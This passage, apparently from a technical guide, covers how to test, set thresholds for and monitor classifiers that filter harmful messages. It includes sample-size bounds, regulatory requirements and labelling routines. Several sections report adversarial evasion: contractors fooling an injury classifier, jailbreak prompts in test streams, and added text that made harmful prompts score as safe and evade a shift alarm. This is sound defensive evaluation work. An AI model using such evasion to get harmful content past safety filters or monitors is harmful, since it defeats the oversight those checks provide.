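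The scores before each update may be too low, because Ming and colleagues built the test sets largely from messages that the guardrail had misjudged, the kind of selection Bowman criticised. Guardrails from other companies, which played no part in the selection, also had difficulty. Qwen3Guard-8B, one of the larger ones, had an F1 of 55.4 on dangerous safety advice and 63.2 on gambling. Its 21.2 on territorial claims is harder to interpret, because one of the examples, a claim that the Chinese city of Chongqing belongs to South Korea, wouldn't violate many companies' policies.

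Recall and the false positive rate are more informative than F1. The original guardrail had its highest F1, 84, on role-play, where it caught 97% of the harmful requests but also flagged 67% of the harmless ones. On gambling, it caught 43% of the harmful requests and flagged 18% of the harmless ones. It needed more harmless examples of role-play and more harmful examples of gambling.

A developer can run a similar test before release by training only on data from before a certain date and testing on kinds of harm that first appeared later. The test set should include the messages that an existing filter got right as well as those it got wrong.

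### How many examples it takes to bound a rare failure

For the most serious violations, such as a credible threat of violence, even a 1% miss rate may be too high. Even a test with no misses only limits how high the rate can plausibly be. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses among n independent harmful examples is (1−p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

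(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1−p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1−p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. A bound of 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 harmful examples without a single miss. If the classifier misses a few, the developer needs more:

| Misses | 95% upper bound | Harmful examples needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 4,740 |
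| 2 | 6.30/n | 6,300 |
| 4 | 9.15/n | 9,150 |

The same formula works for false alarms. The attention probe for Gemini flagged none of 812 harmless long prompts, but its false positive rate could still be 0.37%, or 3,700 false alarms for every million such prompts.

The bound applies only to the distribution the examples came from. If 30 of the 3,000 harmful examples are in Spanish and the rest are in English, the bound for Spanish alone is about 10%, and there is no bound for any other language. The mix of examples also has to match the mix in use. A random sample of messages would roughly match it, but if 0.7% of messages are harmful, developers would have to read about 430,000 messages to find 3,000 harmful ones. They usually have to collect harmful examples in some other way, and the bound then applies to examples collected that way rather than to real traffic.

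The examples must also be independent. If a developer makes 3,000 messages by rewording 100 originals 30 times each, the bound may be closer to 3% than to 0.1%. If the developer changes the classifier to fix a miss and retests it on the same examples, a perfect result no longer supports the bound.

### An early attempt at a very low miss rate

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) show in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* how much work such evidence can take. Their classifier screened sentences a language model had written to continue a story, and had to catch any in which a character got hurt. Paid contractors labelled about 166,000 examples for the first version. They also wrote examples that fooled the classifier, and the team added these and machine-made paraphrases to the training data.

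The team set the threshold so low that the classifier rejected any sentence it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. As a result, it rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences. This did little damage in their setting because the language model could write another sentence, and people liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. A filter on users' messages can't replace a rejected message in this way. On the team's random test data, where 2.4% of the examples contained an injury, only about 9% of the rejected sentences contained one.

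At least two people labelled each of the 100,033 examples in that test, and 2,447 of the examples contained an injury. Three of the team's four classifiers missed two of those 2,447, and the fourth missed three. With two misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 0.26%. Even with that many labelled examples, the test couldn't show which classifier was best, or whether training on the contractors' examples had made any difference on ordinary stories.

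Contractors could still fool the classifier with the help of a tool that suggested changes of wording, despite its low miss rate on random stories. They found a new failure in the final version every 26 minutes on average, compared with every 13 minutes for the first version. This is consistent with the low miss rate because the contractors' examples came from a different distribution.

People who want to get a harmful message past a filter can try different wordings until one works. A fixed test set doesn't measure how well the filter resists this, even if it includes examples from past attacks. The developer needs a separate test in which people who didn't build the filter try to get past it for a set amount of time. The results should include how long each success took and how harmful the message was. The other tests are still necessary even if the filter passes this one, since most of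 its mistakes may involve users who aren't trying to fool it.

### What EU and US texts ask for

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Article 10, as adopted in 2024, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and as free of errors as possible. The data must also reflect the setting where people will use the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness.

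Neither article gives a sample size or a pass mark. Technical standards should eventually add detail, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports delays in publishing them. The requirements for high-risk uses have also been postponed. According to Leaseurope, an association of leasing companies, the European Commission proposed that they apply by 2 December 2027 at the latest to uses listed in the Act itself. Digital Policy Alert reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359) including cybersecurity requirements* that an amendment setting fixed dates came into force on 27 July 2026.

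Content moderation isn't on the 2024 list of high-risk uses, so these articles will often not apply to a message filter.

The main US text, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), is voluntary. It recommends that organisations measure performance in conditions similar to those of deployment and document how far the results apply outside the conditions in which they developed the system. An OOD test would help developers meet the European requirements and follow the US recommendations, but they still have to decide what counts as good enough.

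### A test plan for the harmful-message filter

Suppose the chat service described earlier wants a filter that flags hate speech for moderators. Its users write in English and Spanish, and they can paste long documents. The policy bans hate speech and threats but lets users quote hate speech in order to condemn it. The developer finalizes the filter and its threshold before the test. The pass marks are invented, apart from the 2.4% limit on false alarms, which comes from the number of messages the moderators can read.

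| Expected shift | Test set | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| None (for comparison) | Held-out test split, with no account in both training and test data | None |
| Ordinary traffic | 5,000 random messages from a later month | FPR at most 2.4% |
| Different targets of hate | 500 harmful messages about each main target, including political groups | Recall at least 80% for each |
| New sources | Six datasets, each left out of training in turn, with labels that follow the policy | Recall at least 70% and FPR at most 10% on each |
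| Harmless messages that resemble hate speech | 400 each with profanity, reclaimed slurs and quotations that condemn hate | FPR at most 10% for each |
| Dialect | 1,000 harmless messages in each main dialect | FPR at most 4% for each |
| Spanish | 500 harmful and 2,000 harmless messages by Spanish speakers | Recall at least 80%, FPR at most 3% |
| Length | 500 harmful messages, alone and at the start, middle and end of long texts, plus 1,000 harmless long texts | Recall at most 5 points lower in long texts, FPR at most 4% |
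| Context | 300 harmful and 300 harmless replies that make sense only with the previous message | Recall at least 70%, FPR at most 10% |
| New threats | Harmful and harmless messages on topics that appeared after the training data ended | Recall at least 60%, FPR at most 10% |
| Severe harm | 1,000 independent threats of violence | At most 4 misses, for an upper bound below 1% |
| Deliberate evasion | Timed attempts by people who didn't build the filter | Set separately |

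If the filter accepts a written policy, the plan should also include messages paired with two policies that require opposite decisions.

A result should pass only if its entire margin of error is within the limit. On the 5,000 random messages, a measured false positive rate of 2.0% has a margin of about 0.4 points and just passes. Only about 35 of the random messages will be harmful, too few to measure recall well, so the plan measures recall on other test sets.

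With so many pass marks, even a good filter may miss one by chance. A filter with a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent tests has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. If the filter narrowly fails a test, the developer can repeat the test on fresh examples, but should decide in advance how many repeats to allow.

A service can sometimes release a filter despite a clear failure. If the filter fails only on long texts, the service can limit message length or send long messages to a language model. If it fails only in Spanish, the service can use it for English and rely on user reports for Spanish until the developer collects better training data.

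## Setting the threshold and checking it after release

A classifier's threshold determines which inputs it flags. The best threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is and how many flagged messages people can read, both of which can change while the classifier stays the same.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

Suppose a filter's score p is the true probability that a message is harmful. Letting the message through has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Flagging it has an expected cost of 1−p times the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

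p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) also sets the threshold from the relative severity of the two errors, and assumes the developer may not know the prevalence in use.

A classifier's score is a true probability only for data with the same mix of classes as the training data. If half of the training messages were harmful, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9:1. At a prevalence of 0.7%, the same message has odds of about 9:142, a probability of 6%. For this filter, a true probability of 4.8% corresponds to a score of about 0.88, so a developer who set the score threshold at 0.048 would flag far too many messages. This correction assumes that only the class frequencies differ between training and use.

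### Fitting the threshold to the number of reviewers

The threshold that is best in theory may flag more messages than people can read, in which case it has to be set according to the number of reviewers. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) give realistic figures in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They labelled 540,000 tweets from the same day as HateDay's and found that 0.29% were hateful. That is less than half of HateDay's 0.7%, perhaps partly because HateDay also counted attacks on political affiliation. As with HateDay, no threshold gave both high precision and high recall, but the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores included about half of the hateful ones.

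A service with the same figures might receive a million messages a day and have 40 reviewers. If each reviewer reads 100 messages an hour for eight hours, as Tonneau and colleagues assumed, they can read 32,000 messages, or 3.2% of the total. The developer can set the threshold without labels, at the score that 3.2% of recent messages exceed. The reviewers then find about 1,450 of the day's 2,900 hateful messages, which is 4.5% of the messages they read.

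This assumes one reader per message. Tonneau and colleagues assumed three, which would take 120 reviewers. If two more people read only the messages that the first reader marks as hateful, about 44 reviewers are enough, but nobody catches the hateful messages that the first reader misses.

Some services use two thresholds, as the Gemini cascade does, but send messages that score between them to people instead of a language model. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) shows that if the scores are true probabilities and both kinds of error are equally bad, reviewers should read the messages with scores closest to 0.5. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) looks for the pair of thresholds that needs the least review while letting through at most 5% of hateful posts and automatically flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. The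 10% limit is much too loose for ordinary traffic, because on the service with a million messages it would allow almost 100,000 wrong automatic flags a day.

The developer should choose the thresholds on one set of data and check them on another, as the Gemini team did. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds that if no threshold meets all the limits, the system shouldn't make decisions without people, and that nobody should relax a threshold after seeing the test errors.

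### Why a threshold from a benchmark doesn't carry over

Suppose the developer had instead chosen the threshold on a benchmark where half the messages are hateful. The table shows what happens if the error rates stay the same in use, and what happens if the false positive rate doubles.

| | Benchmark | In use, same error rates | In use, false positive rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 50% | 50% | 50% |
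| False positive rate | 3.1% | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| Precision | 94% | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| Messages flagged per day | | 32,000 | 62,550 |

The precision formula predicts the fall from 94% to 4.5%, but a benchmark can't predict the doubled false positive rate. The 40 reviewers would have time to read about half of the flagged messages. If they read in order of arrival, they would find about 740 hateful messages a day instead of 1,450. They would miss fewer if they read the highest-scoring messages first, because this has the same effect as raising the threshold.

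False positive rates can change by much more than a factor of two between datasets. *DACTYL* (2025) tested detectors of AI-written text and found that one detector's threshold produced a false positive rate above 90% on another dataset. A more cautious detector, with a threshold meant to give a rate of 5%, was expected to wrongly flag about 11,700 of the 75,000 student essays that one university checked in a year, or roughly 16%.

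Fresh data from the same project may not be enough either. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) chose thresholds for pneumonia detectors on validation X-rays. Choosing them on the test labels instead raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) by a further 0.083. That is not a valid way to set a threshold, but it measures how far the validation thresholds fell short. Using the validation data to adjust the detectors' confidence barely reduced calibration error on the test data. The average error fell from 0.172 to 0.169, and the error rose in 9 of 26 runs.

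### Guarantees that depend on the inputs staying the same

A developer can also certify a threshold. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that answer only when their confidence is above a threshold and otherwise pass the input on. A developer might certify, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of such a classifier's answers are right. If every answer checked is correct, 29 labelled answers are enough, by the same formula as for a test with no misses.

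Real classifiers make mistakes, so certifying them takes more labels. If the true error rate is 5%, the developer needs 179 labelled answers for an 80% chance of getting the certificate. Certifying 50 groups of inputs separately takes 450 labelled answers per group, or 13,407 per group if the true error rate is 9%, close to the limit of 10%.

The certificate holds only for inputs like those in the sample. Priye and colleagues tested what happens when the inputs change, using CLINC, a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant. Each classifier had to identify what the user wanted, and some requests were out of scope, meaning they matched none of its options. The precision target was 0.90.

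| Change after certification | Response | Precision | Share of inputs answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight, true frequencies known | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight, frequencies estimated | 0.867 | 0.687 |
| Right answers change, severity 5% | Certify again on fresh labels | 0.913 | 0.517 |
| Right answers change, severity 10% | Certify again on fresh labels | No certificate | 0 |

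When 30% of requests were out of scope and the threshold was unchanged, precision fell to 0.753. Reweighting adjusts the old labelled sample to match the new class frequencies. If out-of-scope requests rise from 6.25% to 30%, each one in the old sample should count 4.8 times and each of the others about 0.75 times. Reweighting brought precision back above the target, but the classifier then answered fewer than half of the requests. When the frequencies had to be estimated from unlabelled inputs, precision stayed below the target.

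The second kind of change is a concept shift. Priye and colleagues kept the inputs the same and turned some of the classifier's confident correct answers into errors. Something similar happens to a hate speech filter when a harmless phrase becomes an insult or the platform changes its policy. Because the inputs look the same as before, no statistic calculated from them can reveal the change, and the developer needs new labels to detect it.

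Even with labels, small changes are hard to detect. A monitor that labelled 5% of traffic caught a change of 2.5% only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 checks. A single test needs about 540 labelled answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7.5%. If people label one answer in 20, the classifier will have given about 10,800 answers by then. The experiments involved sorting requests rather than filtering harmful ones, so the exact figures won't apply to a safety filter, but it will still need fresh labels.

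### Alarms for a change in scores

Since labels are slow and expensive to collect, many monitoring systems check for changes in the classifier's scores instead. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested an alarm of this kind on four safety classifiers. The alarm compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 5% of the reference scores and 35% of the recent ones are above 0.5, the gap at 0.5 is 0.30. The alarm goes off when the largest gap exceeds a limit set from 50 streams without a shift.

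Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. In 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), the alarm went off after the change and stayed silent on a matching stream without one. The average delay was 39.7 prompts with the 100-score window. The alarm eventually went off in all 800 runs, but 106 failed because it also went off too early or on the stream without a change.

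These figures measure how well the alarm detects a change in scores. Leong points out that they don't show that it detects a loss of accuracy, because the stream switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. Even a perfect filter would give the new prompts much higher scores and set off the alarm immediately.

Accuracy can also fall sharply without triggering an alarm. Leong tested 22 harmful prompts with added text that had made one of the classifiers score them as safe. Their scores mostly resembled those of harmless prompts, and that classifier's alarm missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. The runs reused the same few prompts, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often.

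The alarm is also insensitive to rare events. In a simulation, unfamiliar prompts had to make up 20% of the stream before the alarm detected them at least 80% of the time. It would miss a doubling of hate speech from 0.3% to 0.6% of messages. Methods that add up small deviations over time detected unfamiliar prompts at 4% of the stream, but only after more than 900 prompts, and Leong got conflicting results on how often one of these methods raises false alarms on mixed traffic.

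Varied but harmless prompts can also set off the alarm. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the limit on the mixed prompts lowered the rate to 2.6%. A developer should set the limit on real traffic and treat an alarm as a reason to label a sample, because an alarm doesn't show whether the filter has got worse.

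### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods try to estimate accuracy itself from unlabelled inputs. They rely on signs that usually accompany mistakes:

- **Confidence.** The developer finds the confidence level that the right share of labelled validation examples exceeds. If accuracy there is 90% and 90% of the examples have a confidence above 0.7, the predicted accuracy on new data is the share of new inputs above 0.7.
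- **Agreement.** Two classifiers that often disagree can't both be right.
- **Stability.** A classifier that changes its answer when someone slightly alters an image is probably unsure of it.
- **Predicted classes.** If a classifier's answers contain a very different mix of classes from the validation labels, some of them are probably wrong.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured the rank correlation between the predicted scores and the models' true accuracies, which is 1 if a method puts the models in exactly the right order. Here are results for three of the methods:

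| Test data | Confidence | Agreement | Predicted classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with artificial noise or blur (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Online comments, toxic or not (CivilComments) | 0.81 | 0.82 | −0.35 |
| Tissue from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.80 |
| Blond men, in a test of hair colour (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.92 |
| X-rays of women who are ill (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 |

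Nine of the ten methods had a correlation above 0.7 on the artificially damaged photographs, the kind of data that earlier studies had mostly used. The methods were much less reliable on natural shifts, and none worked on every dataset. On CivilComments, the dataset closest to a safety filter's task, two methods did well, but two others had correlations of about −0.8, so they tended to rank the worst models highest.

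The methods did worst on groups for which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. Most blond people in CelebA's training data are women, so models confidently label blond men as not blond, and a method that relies on confidence counts those answers as correct. Yu and colleagues also tested five methods on single categories of another dataset, which had no strong shortcut. The failures didn't occur there, which suggests that shortcuts were an important cause.

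A good rank correlation also doesn't mean the predicted accuracy is right. These methods may help a developer choose between filters for a new market before any labels exist, but deciding whether a filter is good enough still requires labels.

### A labelling routine

The developer needs to label real traffic regularly, including messages that the filter let through. Reviewers who see only flagged messages can measure precision but not recall. If a new insult appears and the filter misses 500 more hateful messages a day, these reviewers see no change. Raising the threshold even makes the results look better, because precision usually rises and the reviewers don't see the extra misses.

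Continuous sampling is possible on a large scale. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run every day for more than a year at Pinterest, an image-sharing site. It samples from everything that users viewed, whether or not a filter flagged it. The system is more likely to select items with more views and higher risk scores, and it weights each item to correct for this when it estimates how common violations are. For the same number of labels, using the risk scores made the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11 times as large.

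A language model labels the items, and people check a random part of its work, because labelling errors distort estimates for rare violations. If 0.1% of items break a rule and the model wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless items as violations, about half of the violations it reports are false. Dobi and colleagues give a correction:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − F) / (R − F),

where R and F are the labeller's recall and false positive rate. If the measured prevalence is 0.19%, R is 0.9 and F is 0.1%, the true prevalence is about 0.1%. When the measured figure jumps, the team has the same items labelled again and experts check the most influential ones before anyone treats the change as real.

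A smaller service can do the following:

1. Each week, label a random sample of flagged messages and another of unflagged ones, without showing the labellers the filter's decision.
2. Have a second person check every unflagged message that the first labeller marked as harmful.
3. Calculate precision, recall and the false positive rate with the weights for a two-part sample, overall and for each main language and dialect.
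4. Record the results with the date, the margins of error, and the versions of the filter, threshold, policy and labelling instructions.
5. Compare them with limits written down before release.

For the service with a million messages a day, reading 2,000 unflagged messages a week would take one person 20 hours. That sample would contain about three hateful messages, so a single week's recall could be anywhere from 25% to 83%. After 13 weeks, the sample would contain about 39, and the range would narrow to 42–58%. Weekly results can therefore reveal a sudden failure, but decisions about recall should use a whole quarter's results, provided the filter and its threshold haven't changed during that quarter.

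The limits should say what happens when the filter crosses them. These are invented examples for the same service:

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| More flagged messages than reviewers can read for three days | Raise the threshold, and label an extra sample of what it now lets through |
| Shift alarm | Label an extra sample within two days |
| Quarterly recall below 40%, including the margin of error | Retrain with newly labelled messages, including missed ones |
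| False positive rate above 10% for one language or dialect, including the margin of error | Stop using the filter for it, and rely on user reports until a new version passes |
| New policy that changes the right label for many messages | Relabel a sample under the new policy before using the filter to enforce it |
| Retrained filter still below the recall limit | Withdraw it |

The developer cannot reliably test the new version on messages used to retrain it, so part of each random sample should stay out of the training data. The new version also needs its own threshold, because the same score may mean something different after retraining.
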